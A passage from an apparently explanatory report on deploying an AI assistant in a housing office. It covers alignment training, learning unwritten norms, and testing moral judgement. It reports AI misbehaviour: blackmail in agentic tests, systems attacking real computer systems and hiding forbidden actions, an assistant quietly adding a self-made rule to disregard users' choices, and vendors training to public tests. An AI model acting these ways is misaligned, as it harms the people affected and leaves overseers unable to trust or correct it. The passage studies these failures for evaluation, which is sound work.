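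| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising *users* on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. Although the user faces the dilemma in the advice conversations and the AI only talks, training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

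The two kinds of training differed most outside the test. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on audits kept separate from the training. Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training.

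The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing it, a model was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. Without that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so a developer that only adds conversations about ethics to its training should not expect the same result.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Although the stories were not about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the team expects larger sets of documents to lower it further. In tests on a smaller model, gains from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

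Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Operators often rename their assistants. If the housing office calls its assistant Holly, it should run its tests under that name and with its own instructions, because the developer's results may not hold for Holly.

Getting a better score on a matching test is also becoming easy. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations. Claude improved the results for all ten without making the models less capable. When a vendor shows the office a high score on a public privacy test, the score may therefore mean only that the vendor trained its system for that test.

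Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey, who works at the same company, gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). His team studies what goes on inside models and, increasingly, why they misbehave. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

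The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training can carry over to situations unlike those in the training material, and that good reasoning and varied material make this more likely. They ran a handful of tests on one company's models, and they say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Lindsey's judgement covers a wider range of attempts, many of which did not carry over. Together, the assessments support preferring a developer that trains on reasons, but training on reasons is not enough to justify trusting the developer's model in a new job.

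The housing office can check for itself whether the training carries over to unfamiliar cases. It could write two sets of test cases, one similar to the developer's training examples and one quite different, and keep the second set from the developer. Suppose further training cuts failures from 20% to 2% on the first set, but only from 20% to 17% on the second. The second improvement is a sixth of the first, so most of what the assistant learned applies only to familiar cases. Such tests cannot cover everything, but they have some predictive value. OpenAI found that models that scored better on a test of respecting warnings also tended to do better in real use.

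### Filters or a narrower job

An operator that doubts the training can add controls outside the model, such as a filter that blocks improper replies before anyone sees them. But Lazar points out that the filter would need moral judgement too. If it blocked every mention of a health condition, the assistant couldn't tell the mother of the boy with asthma to send a doctor's letter, so the filter would have to distinguish proper mentions from improper ones.

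Suppose the assistant sends 10,000 replies a month, of which 20 are improper. A filter that catches 90% of the improper replies and wrongly blocks 2% of the others will stop 18 improper replies and about 200 proper ones. More than nine in ten of the replies it blocks are therefore proper, and if the filter reacts to health conditions, most of those were meant for people who are ill. A stricter filter would catch the last two improper replies but would also block more proper ones.

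Lazar's argument applies to some controls more than others. An adviser with no access to the ranking cannot reveal or alter it, however badly the developer trained the adviser. Somebody at the office had to judge what the adviser should be able to open, but that judgement does not have to be made again in each conversation.

This is also the best argument for giving a system a narrower job. People make the moral decisions in advance, where others can read and challenge them, and the system handles the rest, as with Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's heart monitor. If the housing assistant asked twelve yes-or-no questions and returned a list of documents, a computer could check all 4,096 possible sets of answers against the office's rules. Thirty questions would produce more than a billion sets. Free conversation has no such limit, so the office can only test a sample of the possible exchanges.

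Lazar expects narrowing to get harder as AI systems become more capable. A more immediate problem for a housing office is that it won't learn about damp if its form doesn't ask, and an applicant whose situation doesn't fit the questions will get a correct list that doesn't help her. Narrowing therefore works only if she can easily reach a caseworker, and an office that bought the assistant because it was short of caseworkers may not be able to offer that.

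### What the office should fix as rules

The office can combine the two approaches. A fixed rule suits a duty when the facts that trigger it are easy to check and wrongly granting an exception would do more harm than wrongly refusing one. The office should leave a duty to judgement when the right answer depends on details that nobody can list beforehand. Where possible, it should enforce rules through access limits or fixed forms, because persistent users can sometimes get a model to break its instructions.

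Training or instructions can err in either direction on each duty:

| Duty | How to set it | An over-rigid reply | An over-loose reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep other households' details private | Rule, enforced by access limits | Refuses to tell an applicant what is in her own file | Tells her that a neighbour moved up because of an illness |
| Never misstate an applicant's circumstances | Rule | Refuses to help her describe the damp in her bathroom | Writes that the whole flat is damp |
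| Ask every household for the same evidence | Rule, built into a form | Rejects a hospital's discharge note because the form asks for a doctor's letter | Drops the request because she sounds upset |
| Alert a caseworker when someone is in danger | Judgement, with a short list of cases that always count | Raises an alarm when she says the stairs are killing her | Offers only sympathy when she says her partner has locked her in |
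| Advise her on suitable schemes | Judgement | Lists all thirty schemes and recommends none | Promises her a flat by spring |

An over-rigid assistant tends to repeat the same sentence whatever the applicant asks, and to cite a rule where its purpose does not apply. An over-loose one changes its answer when she asks a third time or describes the same facts with more distress. One assistant can have both faults. It might refuse to discuss asthma because an instruction forbids medical advice, and an hour later help someone else exaggerate the damp.

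Rigidity can also come from rules that nobody at the office wrote. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, covers complaints that Claude had sabotaged users' work. The founder of a dating company said that Claude had quietly added a rule to disregard users' choices about skin colour. An Anthropic spokesman denied any sabotage and said that Claude had been over-cautious, holding too tightly on long tasks to rules it had set for itself. Many people would sympathise with the rule about skin colour, but if a housing office's assistant applied a rule of its own to nine hundred files, it could change the ranking without the housing committee's agreement. The office should have the assistant record every criterion it uses, and have a caseworker compare the record with the published rules.

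A tester can check whether an assistant refuses allowed requests or grants forbidden ones by writing requests in pairs that differ by one morally relevant fact, so that one is allowed and the other is forbidden. For example, one applicant asks for help describing the damp in her bathroom, and another, whose damp is also only in the bathroom, asks the assistant to say that it is everywhere. The tester should report how many allowed requests the assistant refused and, separately, how many forbidden ones it granted. A single refusal rate is not enough, because an assistant that refused half of all requests could have got every pair right or every pair wrong.

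If the assistant refuses too much, the office should first add the rule's purpose to the assistant's instructions, and delete the rule only if that fails. If the assistant grants too much, rewording may not be enough, and it is safer to use a form or an access limit to take the decision away from it. Neither remedy helps with standards that the caseworkers follow but have never written down, such as how much proof it is decent to ask of a newly bereaved person. The assistant would have to learn those from how people respond when someone gets them wrong.

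## Learning a community's unwritten norms

Suppose a woman asks to transfer out of the flat she shared with her husband, who died last week. The housing office's rules require a death certificate, but its caseworkers wait at least a month before asking for one. When a trainee once asked sooner, a colleague took the trainee's letter out of the post tray and rewrote it. Nobody has written this custom down, so an AI assistant that knew only the published rules would request the certificate the same day.

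### Why written standards run out

The office could add the custom to the assistant's instructions once somebody thought of it, but no list would cover every such expectation. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out that groups judge almost every kind of behaviour as acceptable or not, often leave these judgements partly unstated, and can change them quickly. Many norms, such as dress codes and greetings, are also arbitrary, so nobody could work them out from general principles. Norms also depend heavily on the setting. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) report that when they asked people what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named were specific to the scene.

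Gillian Hadfield (2025), an economist who taught law for decades, makes a related argument about training AI on written values in *Alignment is social*. A constitution has to use general terms to last, so a country also needs courts and other institutions to decide what a phrase like "due process" means in a particular case. She compares a robot trained to carry boxes across a room with a person paid by the box. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over because its training didn't cover vases. The person's contract doesn't mention vases either, but the person walks round the vase because they can foresee how the employer and everyone else would react.

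Current language models have learned that people object to broken vases, but they cannot learn from their training text how long a particular office waits before asking a widow for paperwork.

### Six properties of human norms

Malle, Bello and Scheutz define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it. This demand separates a norm from a habit such as brushing one's teeth.

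From this definition and some early surveys, Malle and colleagues draw six properties of norms, each of which places a demand on a machine. The examples in the table come from the housing office:

| Property | Example | What a machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| Norms prescribe, prohibit or permit | Caseworkers must answer letters, must not discuss neighbours, and may offer tea | Prescriptions that set goals, prohibitions that stop them, and permissions that leave them in place |
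| They depend on context | A joke is fine in the staff room but not in an interview about an eviction | A way to recognise the context from the place, the time, the event and people's roles |
| Most members comply, and know that others do | Nearly every caseworker waits a month for the certificate | An estimate of how many people comply, updated by watching and asking |
| Demands vary in strength | Colleagues frown on a late reply but forbid gifts | An estimate of strength, based on how consistently people comply, how firmly they insist and how severely they punish breaches |
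| Norms can conflict | Caseworkers should process a transfer quickly, but should leave a grieving family alone | A method for keeping the total cost of breaches as low as possible |
| Norms form networks | Entering the interview room brings confidentiality, patience and plain speech to mind together | A structure that links norms which apply in the same contexts, with the most widely shared at the centre |

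A machine can store a norm as a value D(*A*, *C*) for an action *A* in a context *C*, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. Asking for the death certificate might have a value of 0.1 in the first month and 0.9 afterwards. A confidence interval around the value can reflect how widely people follow the norm. Checking every possible action against every prohibition would take too much computation, so Malle and colleagues suggest that a machine plan mainly from the prescriptions for its current context and ask when a goal is not among them.

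People learn norms from instructions, from what others do, from the consequences of their own actions, and from approval or disapproval. All of this evidence has gaps. Someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing an observer could see, and people rarely praise anyone for complying. Common behaviour may also reflect a shared desire rather than a norm. On a hot beach many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queuing follows a norm. People queue even though they would rather be served at once, which suggests a norm. A clearer sign is that they tell off anyone who pushes in.

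Disapproval is therefore very informative, but it is rarest where people follow the norms most closely. In a well-run office, a newcomer might wait months to see anyone get the bereavement custom wrong. Malle and colleagues conclude that observation alone will not be enough. They recommend a hybrid approach, in which designers give the machine the legal, moral and social norms of its role at the start, and the machine then updates them from instruction, observation, people's reactions and the advice it asks for.

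### How punishment sustains a norm

Malle and colleagues think a norm could exist without any sanctions. Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast instead treat sanctions as central. In *What is Law?* (2011), they ask how a group can keep order when no police or courts will punish wrongdoers.

Their model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance. Let *P* be the price, *c* the cost of delivering the goods, and *δ* how much a unit of next period's money is worth to the seller now. By cheating one buyer, the seller saves *c*. A buyer who then boycotts the seller for one period costs it *δ*(*P* − *c*), and a boycott by both buyers costs it twice as much. The buyers can deter cheating only by acting together when

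*δ*(*P* − *c*) < *c* < 2*δ*(*P* − *c*)

Suppose the price is 100, delivery costs the seller 55 and *δ* is 0.9. The seller saves 55 by cheating. If only the cheated buyer boycotts, the seller loses 40.5, so cheating still pays. If the buyers boycott jointly, the seller loses 81, so the seller delivers.

The boycott works only if both buyers agree on which behaviour is wrongful, because neither can predict the other's private expectations about matters such as packaging and delivery times. They also need a reason to act on that agreement, because the buyer whose goods arrived safely has to give up a profitable purchase to punish a wrong done to someone else (third-party punishment). In the model, she takes part because otherwise the others would infer that joint punishment had broken down, and nobody would defend her when her own goods failed to arrive.

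On this account, a norm is a shared classification of behaviour that third parties enforce by punishing behaviour it classes as wrong. It becomes law when an identifiable institution, such as a court or a council of elders, deliberately sets the classification. Unwritten norms emerge from everyday interactions, including conversations about whether it was all right for a colleague to leave the milk out.

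The best evidence of a group's norms is therefore what its members punish. A newcomer cannot find the norms just by asking what would be sensible or by copying what is common. The newcomer has to notice a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it, and adjust. Hadfield calls this ability *normative competence*. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the adjustment as covering both what the newcomer does and what it sanctions in others. The definition does not require the group's norms to be good. Hadfield believes that people have this ability in general, and that anyone dropped into any human community, at any point in history, could work out its norms.

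### Hidden rules in a simulated café

Most tests of social knowledge, including those that use written moral cases, check what a model already knows. Li and colleagues, who include Hadfield, built NormGym to test whether a model can learn a norm that it could not have known beforehand. They invented 50 arbitrary norms in four families:

- *Access* (12 norms), such as leaving only by the left door.
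- *Procedure* (11), such as moving only on even-numbered turns.
- *Coordination* (16), such as queuing in a zigzag.
- *Allocation* (11), such as filling the seats from left to right.

The model controls a newcomer who shares a grid representing a café with several scripted characters. The newcomer has goals to complete, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. It can break the norm, but each time it does, it loses as many points as it earns for completing two goals. A red cross immediately marks any character that breaks the norm, and at least one scripted character ignores it, so there are always breaches to observe. After each of 200 steps, the model records its current guess at the norm.

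The researchers then kept the last guess unchanged and tested the model in new situations, three in the café and three in a setting it had not seen, such as a bank or a library. They designed each test so that the shortest route would break the norm. *Joint success* means finishing both goals without any breach.

| | Joint success in the café | Joint success in unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
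| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models never exceeded 4%. The errands were easy, since Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals in the café. GPT-5.6 Sol also followed most norms once the researchers stated them, so its main difficulty was discovering them. The human figure overstates how well people do on average, because the researchers kept only the best of about four attempts at each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of the 25 norms. The researchers wanted to show that people could solve the tasks, not to measure average ability.

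The stronger models improved their guesses quickly in the first 50 steps and then made little progress, even though they kept breaking the norm. They learned most from their own breaches, less from other characters' breaches, and almost nothing from watching others comply. Most human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience.

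In one NormGym run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed at step 40 that nobody was allowed to come within six squares of a character from another group. By step 96, other characters had done so 173 times without a penalty. NormGym penalizes every breach, so any one of these moves disproved the guess, but the model dropped it only after it was penalized itself. Although it could see only the last ten steps and a few earlier breaches, ten steps at that rate would have contained about thirty counterexamples.

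The models also added rules that did not exist. When the researchers split Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% of the rules had no basis in the norm and another 29% merely restated the task. An assistant that learned the bereavement custom this way might also invent several customs that don't exist.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) helped little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version was trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other characters' moves broke the norm. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 tests. Its accuracy at judging moves in the practice exercises rose far more, from 53.4% to 83.6%, but it still hardly revised its guesses after watching others. A larger model might gain more.

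Norms are easier to learn in NormGym than in an office because NormGym's norms never change, its sanctions are public and immediate, and its characters follow scripts. A real caseworker might show disapproval a week later by sending the assistant fewer letters to draft. But NormGym's norms are also harder to guess than real ones because they have no purpose. In a real office, a model that knows what people go through after a death can more easily guess why a caseworker deleted a request for a certificate.

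### Telling norms from habits

A newcomer also has to tell norms from mere habits. Wynn and colleagues, again with Hadfield, tested this with a debating group. Two AI agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions and follow an arbitrary norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal". A third agent joins them for 50 questions. If its message breaks the norm, the others withhold their reasoning and answer only "No response." Seeing that reasoning makes the newcomer's answers more accurate, so it has an incentive to learn the norm.

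The newcomer mostly failed to learn any of the 48 norms with only a memory of its last ten debates, even when Claude Sonnet powered it. The researchers then added a second model that edited each message before the newcomer sent it. They tried four designs for this editor. The first imitated the group's transcripts, and the second stated a rule and then applied it. The third compared the group's messages with those that had drawn a refusal, and the fourth estimated what each member believed the norm to be. The imitation design worked best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average.

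Results varied widely with the kind of norm. Inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase was easiest, and using a word an exact number of times was among the hardest. With one small model, the imitating editor began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when the norm required that word. The two norms differ only in the invented word, so the model was probably responding to surface features and had not grasped the norm.

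Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as always adding a star. The better an editor followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied. Editors that attended to sanctions copied them somewhat less. One editor correctly identified the lightning bolt as a requirement but also listed a star and two unnecessary words.

Children also copy pointless actions, but less when copying has a downside. To test whether models would do the same, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The editors did not become more selective. The newcomer's accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell steeply in nearly all conditions, and by more than half with the strongest editing model.

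Stronger models may be better at telling norms from habits. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave every scripted character a habit that nobody enforced. The model kept its perfect score on six of them. But the red crosses in NormGym show exactly who broke the norm and when. Feedback in an office is usually closer to a reply of "No response.", which leaves the newcomer to work out what it did wrong.

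### When the local norm is unjust

A machine that adopts whatever norms a group enforces will also adopt the unjust ones. Suppose the caseworkers have got into the habit of asking families from one estate for a second proof of income, and correct any colleague who forgets. This is a norm by either definition, and an assistant with excellent normative competence would learn it. NormGym contains seven norms that assign doors, seats or areas by the colour of a character's shirt, and a model earns full marks for complying with them.

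But knowing a norm does not commit anyone to following it. Reformers need to know what a group enforces before they can challenge it, and an assistant that could not detect the estate custom could not report it. This answers only part of the objection, because Hadfield's definition of normative competence also includes adjusting to sanctions. An operator that wants a system to detect some norms without obeying them must require more than normative competence.

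Hadfield answers that AI should align with a society's whole system of institutions. She compares AI agents to people who move to a new country. The country's laws apply to them immediately, and also determine how far the rules of smaller groups, such as religious communities, may differ. Anti-discrimination law might well forbid the estate custom. But appealing to a higher institution does not help when the law itself is unjust, as laws requiring segregation were.

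When someone at her talk asked whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms, Hadfield replied that people should decide this through their institutions, and that alignment with those institutions comes first. Such caution is reasonable, because a system that overrode local norms on its own judgement could impose one developer's values on thousands of communities. Another questioner worried that institutions that rely on AI would need people's cooperation less and could drift away from what people want. Human officials sometimes refuse to carry out an unjust rule, and an office that replaces them with AI assistants that always conform loses that check.

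The theory behind normative competence is some further reassurance. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) concludes that collective punishment lasts only if the shared classification has certain features, including openness and universality. People who gain nothing from a set of rules have little reason to help enforce it, so a very one-sided set should collapse. But this protects only people whose help the group needs. The families on the estate and the man at place 212 have no part in enforcing the housing office's norms, so the caseworkers could keep up an unfair custom for years.

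Malle and colleagues expect communities to make up for bad teachers, such as the users who corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. That can work when bad teachers are a minority, but here the whole office teaches the same wrong lesson. The better protection is their hybrid approach, with the starting norms ranked above anything the machine learns later. The housing office's list of duties already requires the same evidence from every household, so the assistant should refuse to follow the estate custom and should report it to the housing committee. The bereavement custom fits the list because it only postpones a request, and does so for every newly bereaved applicant.

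### How the housing assistant could learn a custom

Since models learn mainly from their own mistakes, the office should let the assistant make them where they do no harm. Malle and colleagues likewise warn against letting machines learn by trial and error on people. If the assistant drafts letters and caseworkers check them before posting, a badly timed request reaches a colleague and not a widow. The assistant could then learn the bereavement custom in four steps:

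1. It records every change that a caseworker makes to a draft, and who made it. One day a caseworker deletes the request for a death certificate.
2. It compares this draft with similar ones that went out unchanged. Caseworkers left the request in a letter to a man whose wife had died three months earlier, so the timing probably matters.
3. It writes the suspected custom in one sentence, with its likely purpose, and asks a caseworker whether that is right.
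4. Once a caseworker has confirmed the custom, the office adds it to the assistant's instructions.

The last step matters most, because GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success was twice as high when it had the norm in writing.

Drafts that caseworkers leave unchanged are also evidence about norms. If caseworkers correct a share *q* of breaches, independently of one another, the chance that *n* breaches in a row go uncorrected is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Suppose one caseworker always signs off "warm wishes", and the assistant suspects that this is a norm. If it were a norm and caseworkers corrected half of all breaches, five drafts without the phrase would all go uncorrected only 3% of the time, so five unchanged drafts suggest that the phrase is just her habit. If caseworkers skimmed the drafts and corrected only one breach in ten, the assistant would need 33 unchanged drafts for equally strong evidence.

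The assistant should learn customs only from the caseworkers' corrections. If it also treated applicants' anger as a sign that it had broken a custom, the people who complained most would train it to favour them.

The assistant should ask before acting on a suspected custom if the corrections fit more than one rule, if only one caseworker has made them, or if nobody will check the result before it reaches an applicant. Hadfield notes that a graphic designer who receives an ambiguous request will ask what the client needs the design for. Any custom that treats groups of households differently should go to the housing committee, even if every caseworker confirms it. If the assistant asks too often, busy caseworkers may start to approve suggestions without reading them, so it could collect minor questions for a weekly meeting.

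Customs also change. If caseworkers start putting the certificate request back in letters to the newly bereaved, perhaps because a new law sets a deadline, the assistant should ask again rather than keep applying what it learned last year.

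## Testing whether a system recognises moral reasons

An assistant that has learned all the housing office's rules and customs still has to notice which facts in a file are relevant to them, and what those facts support. To test this judgement, a tester writes unfamiliar cases, changes relevant and irrelevant facts separately, runs each version several times, and scores the reasons as well as the decision. Researchers developed these steps partly because earlier tests gave misleading results.

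### Three difficulties

Haas and colleagues, who distinguished moral competence from moral performance, describe three difficulties in testing for competence. The first, the "facsimile problem", is that a model may only imitate moral reasoning, which Libert and colleagues summarise as copying its surface form without stable commitments underneath. The standard test questions appear in models' training text, so Haas and colleagues want new ones that reveal when a model is producing the answer the tester would like to hear. One of their examples, according to UAB Reporter, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

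The second difficulty is that many considerations interact. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but seldom when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose substituting both morally relevant and irrelevant facts into each test question to see whether a model can tell them apart.

The third difficulty is moral disagreement between cultures and between areas of life. No test design can remove it, and Haas and colleagues suggest that the field may need a global effort to write culturally specific tests. A single office can partly avoid the problem by testing how a decision changes when the facts change. Caseworkers who disagree about whether asthma should take priority over overcrowding can still agree that a child's claim to move out of a damp flat weakens once the damp has gone.

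### What most tests leave out

*Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025, found that few published tests deal with these difficulties. Sixty-six papers used fixed sets of cases, which may have been in the training data of later models. All but one recorded the model's verdicts, but only 33 prompted models for justifications, and only three tested whether a model recognises that it needs more information. Fifty-two compared answers with a reference standard, such as crowdsourced judgements. Ten considered whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

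The largest gap concerned *moral sensitivity*, the ability to pick out the morally relevant facts of a situation. Nearly all the papers used cases in which an author had already picked out those facts. By the survey's count, only one gave models a raw stream of information. Authors leave out irrelevant details and choose verbs such as "steal" or "save" that signal what is at stake. A housing file isn't edited this way, and the fact that matters most may be one line in a repair log, between two rent statements.

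### Finding the relevant facts among noise

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues tried to measure how much difference this help makes. Six models analysed 12 tidy cases from earlier research, and 22 members of the public analysed three each. Both groups had to identify the relevant facts, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and list what other information would be useful. Then 590 people compared pairs of these answers without knowing who or what had written them. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant facts.

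For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases without morally loaded words and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at naming the relevant facts. The researchers also tested professional philosophers, who did no better than the public.

The drop was real but moderate. The analysis gave each system a coefficient *β*, and the system's chance of beating the human answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*β*)). Among the models that ended up behind the public at naming relevant facts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop. Its *β* fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means it went from winning about 53% of comparisons to about 41%. The design also favoured people, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. The two experiments used different cases, so noise may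 not explain the whole drop. Lazar, one of the researchers, now considers 12 cases too few.

His group returned to the question with 1,000 cases and eight newer models in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). Each model listed the relevant facts in the original case, then did the same for versions with an unrelated story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat added. These additions did not change which facts were relevant, so a model's lists should have matched, and checking this required no answer key or judge.

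To compare two lists, the researchers used another model to convert the text into vectors, which are long strings of numbers that represent meaning. They matched each item with the most similar item in the other list and averaged the similarities, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, which served as a floor. Lists for clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Noise often changed how many facts a model listed but, on this measure, hardly changed their content. A much weaker model scored close to the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least large failures.

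An average similarity score could miss a small change that matters. Suppose a model lists eight facts from a clean file but overlooks one, the child's asthma, when noise is added. If the other seven match at 0.86 and the closest match for the asthma is an unrelated item at 0.61, the average is still 0.83. The researchers accept that their measure may be too coarse, and that a model giving generic lists would also score well.

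In 2025 the researchers made the task hard by removing morally loaded words, whereas in 2026 they preferred cases with the most moral vocabulary and added noise around them. The newer result is therefore good evidence that current models are hard to distract from clearly flagged facts, but weaker evidence that they recognise the moral importance of flatly worded entries such as "mould to ceiling, cot now in hall". Lazar thinks that moral sensitivity in written cases "basically seems solved", and he may be right about such entries too. An office can check by including some in its own test files.

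### Scoring the reasoning

Researchers who score models' reasoning have had a similar dispute. *MoReBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios for judging how a model reasons, regardless of what it decides. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in an article also called *MoReBench*, explain that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for these scenarios. Each criterion is weighted from −3 for a grave fault to +3 for an essential point, and another model judges whether the reasoning meets it.

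The best models scored roughly 60% to 70% overall. Models met over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but fewer than half of those about logical process, such as weighing one consideration against another. In one scenario, pupils rely too much on an AI chess tutor shortly before a tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the tutor could hinder learning, but did not address this in its conclusion. GPT-5-mini weighed the pupils' independence against the value of the tutor's support, and suggested adapting the amount of help.

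Nobody had measured what philosophers would score on the same task, so it was unclear whether 70% was poor. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* instead gave models the philosophers' task of writing the criteria. The three leading models' criteria covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in the philosophers' own, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. Part of the shortfall therefore came from the original task, since a short analysis leaves out points that a checklist would include.

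*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* also criticises the human criteria. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, but many were ambiguous, combined several demands or assumed one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against the instructions, and a second model reviewed its proposed changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

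Rewriting the criteria explains much of the shortfall, but it does not show that the models reasoned well, because more general criteria are easier to meet. Models also decided which criteria were too narrow, and GPT-5.4 was one of the models whose scores rose. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%, so the revised test hardly separates weak models from strong ones. Some of the stricter human criteria had required an answer to explain how a consideration affected the conclusion, which is close to the skill Handoko and colleagues found weakest. The revised test also cannot show whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it, a limitation acknowledged in the re-analysis.

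To avoid both problems, the housing office should have caseworkers answer the same test cases under the same instructions, and score their answers alongside the assistant's. It should also split each criterion into single points. For example, an answer would earn one point for mentioning that damp makes the asthma worse, and another for using this to decide the household's priority. An answer like Gemini's about the chess tutor would earn only the first.

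### Irrelevant facts that change a decision

Something else can sway a model's choice even when it lists the right facts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories or images before moral questions. The stories and images were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant (one unpleasant story was about a foul smell). Many of the questions, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, had a clear answer.

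In these clear cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, more than 30 percentage points less likely on average to choose the action that followed the moral rule. Neutral and pleasant stories also made that choice less likely, so some of the effect probably came from confusion rather than mood. The effect on GPT-4.1, a much larger model, was weaker and often undetectable. Instructions to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and increased it in two of the models. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. In one case, the model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood after the events in the story, which is relevant to what someone is likely to do, not what they ought to do.

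Kilov and colleagues used the same stories in 2026 and found little effect. They tested stronger models and measured which facts a model listed, while Shaw and colleagues measured what a model chose. An office needs to test both which facts a model lists and what it chooses.

The required answer format can affect a model's answer as much as the content of the case. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave different, and sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions when they had to write a brief reply instead of choosing from a list. If the housing assistant will write letters to applicants and fill in a priority field, a multiple-choice test is not an adequate test of either task.

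Facts about the user can also shift a model's judgement. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, ran 12,000 conversations with two small models. In each one, the user named a profession, discussed its work in neutral terms for four messages, and then asked the model to rate how wrong an act was from 0 to 100. Across twenty professions, GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36.2 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's by 21.7. Gemini's rating for killing stayed near 99.5 for every profession.

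Neither model reasoned before answering, and newer models may answer more consistently. "Breaking the law" is so vague that a model might reasonably interpret it as different offences for a judge and a community organiser. The study had no condition without a profession, so it cannot show which ratings were distorted. But a housing applicant's job has no bearing on whether she must declare a lodger, so the assistant should give a debt collector and a nurse the same answer. The office can test this the same way it tests for discrimination based on applicants' names.

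### Decisions that fit together

Lazar distinguishes three properties of judgement across cases. *Consistency* means giving the same answer to the same input, and *robustness* means giving the same answer after an irrelevant change. *Coherence* means that answers to relevantly different cases make sense together. He considers coherence the hardest to achieve and the most important in unfamiliar situations, because an incoherent system's past decisions are a poor guide to its next one.

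The test with 100 sets of seven increasingly strong statements, which an earlier section described, measures coherence. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, call each set a ladder. They had models choose between each rung and an unrelated statement 20 times, with the order reversed in half the trials, and repeated this with 30 unrelated statements. If *pₜ* is the share of choices won by rung *t*, a coherent model should satisfy

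*p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *p*₇

In a housing version, the ladder could describe a child's asthma, from an occasional cough to repeated stays in intensive care. The fixed alternative could be a family of five in one bedroom. Suppose a model gives the child priority this often:

| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 9 | 16 | 19 |

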